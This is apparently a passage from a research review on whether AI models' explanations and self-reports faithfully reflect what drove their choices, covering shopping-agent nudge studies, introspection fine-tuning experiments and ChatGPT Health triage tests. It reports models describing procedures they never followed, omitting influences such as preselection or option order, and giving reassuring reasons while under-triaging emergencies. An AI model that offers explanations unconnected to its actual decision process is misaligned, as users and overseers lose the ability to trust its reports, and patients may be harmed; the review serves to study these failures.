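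Not all of these differences are contradictions. One question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while in the matching scenario the model plays "Peter" or "Kate" and is asked whom it likes. A model can answer that people generally put looks first and choose differently in the role without contradicting itself. The study also collected only answers such as "Yes" or "A", not explanations, so it can't show whether a model would have given a good reason for departing from its principle.

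Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new session for every prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answer often keeps its later answers consistent with it. The same tendency could make a trace written after the answer fit the decision without describing how the model reached it.

### Influences a buyer would want to know about

In Freedman and Toni's main problems, every attribute a model could name was a respectable reason for a choice. A buyer may care more about influences that nobody would give as a reason, such as the shop having already selected an item.

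Such influences are strong in the one study here of ordinary grocery shopping. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online supermarket to buy tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta for a meal with friends. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and chose between two products in each category. One version of the shop preselected one of the two products, and another labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was favoured equally often, so agents that ignored the preselection or label would have bought the favoured product half the time.

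With reasoning off, the agents bought the preselected product about 92% of the time and the labelled one 96% of the time. With high reasoning effort, the figures were 86% and 98%. More reasoning therefore slightly weakened the influence of preselection and strengthened that of the label. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's purchases of preselected products from 84% to 48%, which eliminated the effect of preselection, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's.

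Unlike a customer satisfaction label, a preselected box contains no information about the product, so an accurate trace would often have to read "I kept the milk that was already selected." The software logged the agents' reasoning, but the paper analyzes traces from a letter-counting pre-test, not from the shopping. It therefore shows what influenced the grocery choices but not whether the agents mentioned those influences.

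Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, examined what shopping agents wrote. The 17 models compared pairs of products in a simulated online store and had to write out their thoughts before each action, so their traces are reason-first. The researchers varied prices, ratings, viewing order and short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" A higher rating raised o4-mini's probability of choosing a product by 81 percentage points. Viewing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's by 89 points. The messages raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 37 points, and by 56 when the products had the same price and rating. Among 30 people given the same choices, the effects were 5 points for rating, 4 for viewing order and 10 for the messages.

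Another model, GPT-4o, then read the agents' thoughts and notes and recorded whether they mentioned the price, the rating, the message or something else, and which of these decided the choice. Overall, the agents most often mentioned the factors that had the largest measured effects. Cherep and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, warning that the thoughts may not be faithful and that GPT-4o may have misread them. The comparison uses only totals, so it doesn't show that an agent mentioned the best-seller message in the particular trials where that message decided the choice. GPT-4o also had no category for viewing order, the factor that almost entirely determined GPT-4.1 Nano's choices.

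Disclosing these influences would be useful because users can counteract them. When the prompt included a statement that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect on the agents' choices.

The same experiment shows that choices alone may not reveal the process behind them. When products could differ in rating, a lower price raised Llama 4 Maverick's probability of choosing a product by 30 percentage points. When ratings were equal, the effect was 93 points. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents look at ratings first and turn to price when ratings don't decide the choice. But a weighted sum can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a better rating adds 3 to a product's score and a lower price adds 1.5. If A has the better rating, making it the cheaper product instead of the more expensive one raises its probability of being chosen from 0.82 to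 0.99, a small increase because A was already likely to be chosen. If the ratings are equal, the same change raises it from 0.18 to 0.82. A model that writes "I compared the ratings first, then the prices" could therefore name the right attributes but describe a procedure it never followed.

According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI agents are also much more likely to select a product if the shop tags it "Overall Pick", and less likely to if the shop tags it "Sponsored".

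The weight a model gives such a cue can be expressed in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. In the logistic model, the effects of the sentence and the higher price cancel exactly at this point, so the price increase equals the weight of the sentence divided by the weight of price.

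Six of the cues each won at least 95% of the choices at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $32 on a $150 pair of headphones. One of the largest premiums went to a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two sentences give the same information. The models could reply only "Left" or "Right", so the study has no explanations to check. Even if a trace named a best-seller claim as an influence, the buyer would not know whether the claim could outweigh a price difference of $2 or $30.

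The buyer's wording can also change the choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as hedonic (for pleasure), such as a treat after earning a small reward, and others as functional, such as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product with a hedonic prompt as with a functional one.

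A natural explanation would be "Since this is a treat, quality matters more than price." This matches a theory that people become more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price when they buy something for pleasure. Sun and colleagues tested the theory on ten of the models by varying price and quality separately. Both sensitivities changed as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. Only one did in another 62%, and both changed in the opposite direction in the remaining 12%. The explanation would therefore often be plausible but wrong about how much quality and price affected the choice. The models had to answer A or B, so Sun and colleagues did not test whether they would give this explanation.

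A model's choice may also reflect values that the buyer doesn't share. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people in the United States and six models whether to buy a gift fruit basket at a local farmers' market for $50 or at a large chain supermarket for $45. The baskets were about the same, and both shops were equally convenient. 76% of the people chose the market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in all 100 runs, while the other five models, all from 2024 or earlier, each chose it at most 5% of the time.

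The prompt allowed only a single letter as an answer, so nobody knows what reasons the models would have given. Claude may have chosen the market because it favoured local farmers, or because the market was listed first. When Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in some of their multiple-choice tasks, all six models' answers changed substantially. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning could reveal such values, although the user would still have to notice them.

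## Can a model report how heavily it weighs each attribute?

Freedman and Toni asked models to name the one attribute that mattered most in a choice. A shopper who lets a model fill the basket every week may want to know more, such as how heavily the model generally weighs sugar against price. If asked in a separate conversation, the model will readily give a number for each attribute. These numbers are hard to check. Most people prefer cheap cereal to expensive cereal, so a model could give a fairly accurate report from common sense, without any information about its own choices.

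### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models to have preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 fictional choosers who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. Each chooser's options differed on the same five attributes every time, such as square footage and ceiling height for condos. For each chooser, they drew five target weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

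They then used the weighted sum of the attributes to work out what each chooser would pick. This gave 50 choices per chooser, 5,000 in all. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on these choices. The training examples contained only the options and the choices, not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues tested what the models had learned by having them make 50 new choices for each chooser, each in a separate conversation. They then used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. The learned weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so most of the training had worked.

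Finally, the researchers showed the models two options in fresh conversations and asked "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", on a scale from −100 to 100. The models had to leave out the decision itself, so they could not infer the weights from an answer they had just written. The researchers averaged ten reports per chooser, and these averages correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

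The learned weights did not match the random targets exactly, and some of the mismatch could have come from common-sense preferences left over from before the fine-tuning, which a model might guess. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models the same questions. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 for the fine-tuned models' own reports.

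However, these correlations are weaker evidence that a model can report how *heavily* it weighs each attribute than they seem. Suppose a model could report only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and always answered 50 or −50. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports would correlate with them at √3/2, or about 0.87. If it got the direction right for only 81% of the attributes, the correlation would still be 0.54. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the models can describe their decision processes accurately and quantitatively. But the correlations alone are also consistent with models that report the direction of most weights correctly and little about their size.

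### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, on examples of correct reports. Each example paired the question about a chooser's weights with that chooser's target weights. They trained on 50 choosers, tested on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers deliberately used the target weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights describe the models' choices better. The choices probably deviated from the targets toward common sense, so a model trained on the learned weights might have improved just by shifting its reports toward common sense too.

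In the last experiment, the models made choices on behalf of 100 characters who had not appeared in the training examples. For example, they decided which of two cereals Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would prefer. The models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would like. Before training on accurate reports, the correlation between the weights they reported and the weights behind these choices was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After training, it rose to 0.71 and 0.70, respectively.

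This experiment comes closest of the three to the shopper's question, because the researchers had not planted the preferences. It is also the hardest to interpret, because common sense can shape both the choices and the reports. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model that avoids sugar might report sugar's weight as 80, because sugar matters a lot, or as −80, because sugar counts against a cereal. A hundred examples with signed answers would teach the model which convention to use and raise the correlation, even if they gave it no new information about its choices. The experiment has no control for this.

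### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Random weights rule out guessing, but they don't show that a report is grounded. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe how an experimenter's change to a model can also make the model's report accurate by a route that does not pass through the thing it describes. For example, training on Macbeth's choices might produce a tendency to pick condos with low ceilings and, separately, a stored fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then come from the stored fact rather than from the tendency that drives its choices. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says that they rely on a mental shortcut, but only because they have read that everyone does. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where Morris and Plunkett expect stored self-knowledge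 to fail because training can't supply a fact about every situation.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their study may have retrieved a stored description of themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree, though they call the study the most carefully controlled positive result in its field.

The direct test for grounding is to change only the thing a model reports on and see whether the report changes to match. Nobody knows how to do this cleanly for a preference, which may involve many parts of the network. Tang, Kim and colleagues did it for simpler quantities, including the activation of a single neuron, in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They trained a small Llama model to read a text and report how strongly a particular neuron had responded to a particular word. After ordinary training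 on correct answers, the reports closely tracked the neuron's natural activity. But when they overwrote that activity with a random value, the reports often did not match it. For neurons in late layers, reports about any word except the last were no better than chance. The model had evidently learned to predict the neuron's activity from other information.

Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also overwriting the neuron during training and treating the new value as the correct answer. The resulting reports followed the overwritten values much better. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, which supports Morris and Plunkett's expectation that grounded reports generalize better to new situations. However, the ability did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of training.

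The second round of training by Plunkett and colleagues resembles the ordinary training in this experiment. It rewarded reports that matched the right numbers, however the model arrived at them. The training may therefore have made GPT-4o's reports more accurate (the rise from 0.54 to 0.74) without making them more grounded.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought one existing experiment avoided the problem. Lindsey had inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". The pattern for text in capital letters, for example, has nothing to do with injections, so it seemed the model could answer "yes" only by detecting the change. Morris and Plunkett later added a caveat after a reader pointed out that the pattern might make the model more likely to discuss the concept, and that answering "yes" would let it do so.

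Singh and colleagues tested another explanation on open-weight models. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with [concept]". In one version of the test, they injected a pattern and had Llama-3.1-70B choose between three explanations. It chose an injection in 40% of trials and the prompt in 38%. The model may have detected something unusual without identifying the cause.

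### Do the choice and the report use the same parts of the model?

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether models' reports are grounded in the preferences themselves. They repeated the first experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models whose internals anyone can examine, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Plunkett is an author of both papers, so the replication is not fully independent. The team trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model's layers, on the choices of 100 characters, but never trained these models to report anything.

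Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights behind their choices and the targets. Before training, all the models except the smallest gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because the same common sense shaped both. As they learned the random preferences, their reports stopped matching their choices, and only the largest model's reports began to match again. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores because they tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed.

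In a further training run, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good choices on a character's behalf before it learned to describe accurately how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the targets at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. For much of the training, a user who saw only the model's good choices would have had no reason to distrust its inaccurate reports.

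Google's Gemma-4 models did not show this delay. Their reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor, and only the 31-billion-parameter version ever gave good ones. The low scores also depended on the model answering immediately. Atkinson and colleagues found that when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although they tried this in only one run.

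The researchers think the late improvement happened because the preferences moved to earlier layers. Information only travels from earlier layers to later ones, so a report can't draw on a preference held in layers after those that produce the report. The evidence from the 32-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. When the researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time, the later version's behaviour and reports changed five or six layers earlier than those of the version that reported badly.

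Atkinson and colleagues then tested the idea by controlling which layers could store a model's preferences. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 and froze the rest. The smaller adapter doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because reports scored around zero or below when they froze the early layers and trained only later ones. This is the paper's best evidence that location matters, because the researchers changed the location themselves. It also suggests that the smaller models may have scored negatively because they stored their preferences only in late layers. The researchers offer this as speculation, and it doesn't explain why the reports would be reversed instead of random.

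If a report is grounded, the model should use some of the same parts to choose and to report. Atkinson and colleagues checked this with attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output without switching off the parts one by one. They trained a small adapter on one new character and took measurements with the adapter set to seven strengths between off and fully on. At each strength, they calculated how much a slight change in each part's output would alter the model's prediction, then multiplied this by the size of the output. A part's score is the average of these products over the seven strengths.

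They did this once while the model chose between A and B and once while it wrote the numbers in its report. This gave them two long lists of scores, **a** for choosing and **b** for reporting, which they compared by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The result is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

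The comparison used 32 matched pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same character from the same data, but one was attached to the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model, which reported badly, and the other to the late version, which reported well. Atkinson and colleagues kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well and the reports differed sharply in accuracy. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 both to choose and to report. The inaccurate ones also relied most on layer 38 to report, but they relied most on layer 49 to choose, and a preference at that layer would be unavailable to the report.

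Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

The method can therefore distinguish a group of accurate reporters from a group of inaccurate ones without anyone reading the reports. It can't show whether a single model reports accurately, because the two groups' scores overlap. The similarity scores might also reflect some other difference between the early and late versions, since all the accurate reporters were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early version alone, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely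 excluded zero.

They regard high similarity as sufficient evidence that a report is faithful. This goes too far, because a grounded report can still be wrong.

### How well do people know their own weights?

For decades, many psychologists would have expected people to be bad at reporting how heavily they weigh each attribute. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people failed to report what had influenced them. They argued that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, without observing the process that led to it. On this theory, people's reports are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, but only because their judgment happens to match it.

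In one of their best-known studies, shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a row. According to the forum essay *The limits of introspection*, shoppers chose the right-most article four times as often as the left-most, whichever article it was. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that no shopper mentioned position as a reason, and that almost all denied its influence when asked. A model would be doing the same thing if it chose the oat flakes because of their place on the list and then praised their fibre.

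The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical reading of this study. It argues that position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process but not part of it, so their failure to mention it does not show they were wrong about the process. Even if that is right, it is little help to readers of a decision trace, who usually want to know the causes.

More recent evidence suggests that people have better self-knowledge than earlier work indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, described by nine attributes each, and then report how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of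 homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues presented the attributes in a table, and size and kitchen quality are obvious reasons to choose a home. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under these conditions. An article's place in a row is hard to notice and is not a respectable reason to choose it. But Morris and colleagues also found evidence that accurate reports are not only plausible guesses. They showed other participants a person's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People may know something about their choices that observers can't learn by watching them, though Morris and colleagues note that it could be memories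 of earlier choices or theories about themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues conclude that their trained models, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75, are similar in accuracy to people, whose highest correlation they give as about 0.80. The highest is 0.86, but neither human figure is a fair comparison. About half the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, so they could achieve a perfect correlation just by naming it. They had also just made 100 choices, whereas the models had no earlier choices to refer to. The calculations differed too, because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the choosers. The claim of similar accuracy holds up when the people are pooled as well. Morris and colleagues did this in a single regression, and the standardised slopes, which are roughly comparable to correlations, were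 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films.

People were less sure of their method than of their weights. Only 40% appeared to weigh and add up all the attributes. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding based on one attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with 17% expected by chance.

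This question doesn't arise in the model experiments, because the researchers generated the training choices by weighting each attribute and adding the results. Real preferences may also include a cut-off, such as never paying more than $6 for cereal, or a condition, such as caring about sugar only when the cereal is for a child. Neither rule can be expressed as five numbers, so even a model with perfect access to its preferences could not report them correctly in this format.

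### From a set of weights to an explanation of one choice

A good report of general weights may still misidentify what drove a particular choice. Here are invented figures for a model that chooses between cereals:

| Attribute | True weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | 60 | 40 |
| Low sugar | 50 | 60 |
| Protein | 20 | 30 |
| Fibre | −10 | 0 |
| Artificial colour | −40 | −50 |

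The two columns correlate at 0.94, higher than any average in these studies. But they can still disagree about what drove a choice. If the chosen cereal is better than its rival by the same amount on price and sugar, and equal on everything else, price was the main driver according to the revealed weights, but sugar was according to the reported ones.

Everyday decision traces also differ from these reports because Plunkett and colleagues asked for the weights directly, on a numerical scale and without a decision. They point out that this tests what models can report when asked, whereas most research on chain of thought tests what models mention without being asked. A model that can accurately report how much sugar counts might never use that ability when it explains a purchase, and might instead write whatever makes the chosen box sound sensible. Most of the evidence also comes from models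 that researchers had fine-tuned, either on the preferences or on the reports. Singh and colleagues observe that such studies show which abilities training can produce, and that models without that training may lack them.

Singh and colleagues also note that anyone with enough of a model's choices can estimate how heavily it weighs each attribute, as Plunkett and colleagues did to check the reports. A shopper who worries about sugar could have the model choose between a few dozen made-up pairs of cereals and count how often it picks the sweeter one. When a decision comes up only once, such as whether a father's chest pain needs an ambulance, the family can rely only on the model's explanation.

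## In an emergency, do the stated reasons match the recommended urgency?

A family that asks about a father's chest pain gets one recommendation and one set of reasons, and can at least check whether the reasons support the recommendation. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 such replies from ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

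The study used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. It tested each of these 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

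The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the exact prompt, which required an explanation of at most 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence from 0 to 100%. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. The explanation came before the letter in the visible reply, but the model may have already chosen the letter in hidden reasoning, since the study log lists a "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini as the underlying model.

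### Where the 52% comes from

The study is best known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies). All 64 replies came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that acids build up in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

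| Emergency | Under-triaged, with findings | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The under-triage rate across all six conditions is 17%, but this is no better an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the researchers picked the conditions by hand. They also tested the classic cases more than two weeks after the others, possibly on an updated model. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one reviewer pointed out that the variants barely affected the triage results, so the study did not really amount to 960 separate tests. For the same reason, the 32 asthma replies are closer to two questions asked 16 times each.

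The remark playing down the symptoms affected the borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency. ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 3.3% of replies without the remark (8 of 240) and 13.3% with it (32 of 240). Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent advice, and 30 of the 32 shifts with the remark stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. The remark seems to have made borderline recommendations less stable without consistently making them less urgent. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The study does not report how often the explanations mentioned the remark, so we can't tell whether readers would have learned of its influence.

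### Bad reasons that fit the recommendation

The asthma patient is a 36-year-old man who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with findings, his blood oxygen is 93–94%, his peak flow (how fast he can breathe out) is 62% of his personal best, and his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Someone breathing fast normally has low carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests his breathing is starting to fail.

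One of ChatGPT Health's explanations described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". But according to the explanations, the patient was not in obvious respiratory failure, because he could speak in full sentences and wasn't using his neck muscles to breathe. They recommended prompt medical attention, and the letter answer was C.

Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes this pattern as recognising dangerous findings and still reassuring the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the model "rationalized" the warning sign away. This wording suggests that the model chose C first and justified it afterwards, which the text can't show. C follows from the stated reasons, which are that D is for patients whose lives are already in immediate danger and that this man's is not. According to the guidelines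 cited in the study, the mistake is to wait for obvious respiratory failure when the findings show that it is approaching. Barez and colleagues would call this reasoning unsound, but the explanation may still be faithful.

The ketoacidosis explanations contain a similar mistake. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes is thirsty and slightly nauseated, and his blood tests show high glucose, high ketones and slight acidity. ChatGPT Health correctly identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis, which is an emergency even when it is mild. In the five under-triaged replies, it cited reassuring signs, such as normal potassium, normal kidney function and his ability to keep down sips of water, and recommended C. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar.

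However, the other 11 replies to the same vignette recommended D, sometimes with very similar explanations. One that ended in D warned that even mild ketoacidosis "can worsen quickly", while one that ended in C warned that it "can progress". Someone who read only these warnings could not tell which letter came next. The explanations may have left out what decided between C and D, or the difference may be due to randomness in how the model picks words.

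Comparing the versions of a scenario with and without laboratory results gives some evidence that the stated reasons influenced the recommendations. All five under-triaged replies came from the version with laboratory results, the only one that included the reassuring potassium and kidney results. The match is closer in a scenario about a sore throat. When the patient had a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health recommended home care in all 16 replies, and the explanations cited those results. Without the results, it recommended more urgent care in 13 of 16 replies, and the explanations cited the need to check for strep. The recommendation and the reasons changed together, as they would in a perturbation test of a faithful explanation.

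This evidence is weak because the two versions differ in many facts. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would remove only the statement that the asthma patient can speak in full sentences and check whether the recommended urgency changed from C to D.

The confidence figure did not help identify errors either. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it chose an acceptable letter and 76% when it did not. Among replies to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a better answer.

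When a patient reports suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a crisis line, but it gives no reasons for showing it. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 replies to the version without laboratory results and in none of the 16 replies to the version with normal results, although the patient's risk was the same and ChatGPT Health recommended C in every case. The researchers describe the banner as a feature of the platform, so the model's explanation may be unrelated to whether the banner appears.

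### The same case answered in prose and with a letter

According to the medical news site Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A peer reviewer had suggested letting the model answer freely, since it might then hedge more. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but tested no other prompts.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, compared the formats on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In one experiment, they used an asthma case of their own to test five models. Each model saw the case 25 times when required to answer with a letter and 25 times when allowed to answer in free text. With a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. With free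 text, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

The first version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage. The researchers have since withdrawn this as a general claim, because a larger experiment gave the opposite result. They gave the original 60 vignettes to six models in four formats, two with the original wording and two with the same facts rewritten to sound like a patient's message. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

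| Case wording | Required answer | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Under-triage, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The overall scores are less impressive than they look. The physicians labeled C acceptable for 38 of the 60 vignettes, so a system that always answered C would score 63%.

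The effect is much larger in the emergency column. Answering the same patient's messages in free text instead of with a letter raised under-triage from 21% to 50%. But the models still advised prompt action in free text. For ketoacidosis described only by symptoms, they typically wrote that the patient should check his glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't test. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often classed this as C. When the models answered the same message with one letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

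Part of the problem is that the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". Advice to see a doctor today fits neither, so the judges have to decide which way to round it when the reply is free text, and the model has to decide when it must choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also note that each format produces a new reply, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. A patient told to go to the emergency room now may also act differently from one told to check his ketones first.

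The correct answer is disputed. A physician who audited a sample of the free-text replies judged C appropriate for those about asthma and symptom-only ketoacidosis, and did not accept that the asthma cases had to be D. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 answers counted as errors in the original study were not errors, and "still speaking in full sentences" was a reasonable ground for C. This is one physician's opinion against that of three who worked from published guidelines, so it doesn't settle the matter. It is safer to call the reasoning unsound for ketoacidosis with laboratory results, which all six models sent to the emergency department in every run and every format.

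Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried to prevent this kind of mistake with a prompt that told the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, up from 86.7% when it gave only a letter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The researchers ran this prompt only once per case, but the 15-point drop shows that telling a model to follow a sensible clinical procedure can make its recommendations worse.

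### What the model encodes before it answers

If a model gives a different answer when it has to choose a letter, it may have understood the case differently, or it may have understood the case the same way but turned that understanding into a different answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, to find where the difference arises. They used the same 60 vignettes and put the answer instructions after the case description. In the letter format, the models wrote no explanation before answering.

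The researchers trained probes to detect whether the physicians' acceptable levels included emergency care. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen emergency case above a randomly chosen other case. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On activations from the case description, the probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses a letter, they scored 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen.

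They also used sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to break a model's activations into thousands of "features", few of which are active at once and many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The features they had identified as medical responded strongly to the case description but were inactive at the last token in all 60 cases and all three models. The features active at that token mostly responded to the answer instructions.

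These findings suggest that the format matters mainly when the model selects its answer. They do not show that the model has lost the information about the patient by then. Another tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, still detected medical content at Gemma 12B's last token, though it was secondary to the answer format. Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, although the probe detected almost no information about emergencies at that point. A model can also draw information from the case description in layers after the one the researchers measured.

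Comparing the formats is less informative for the case description. The models read the case before the answer instructions, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the activations there must be the same in both formats, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried switching off or strengthening features related to the format, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers. Their evidence shows where the format effect coincides with a change in the activations, but not what causes the effect.

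The effect also changed direction between models. With patient-style messages, answering in free text raised Gemma 4B's score from 55.0% to 71.7%, but lowered Gemma 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7% and Qwen's from 75.0% to 68.3%. The drop for Qwen could be due to chance. Gemma 4B's problem seems to involve which letter stood for which level. In 14 cases it chose B when C was correct, yet got the level right in free text. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of letters and levels, its average score rose to 69.8%, almost as high as with free text. A doctor reading the model's explanation would be unlikely to suspect that the order of the options had affected the recommendation.

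### A gap between knowledge and output, and attempts to close it

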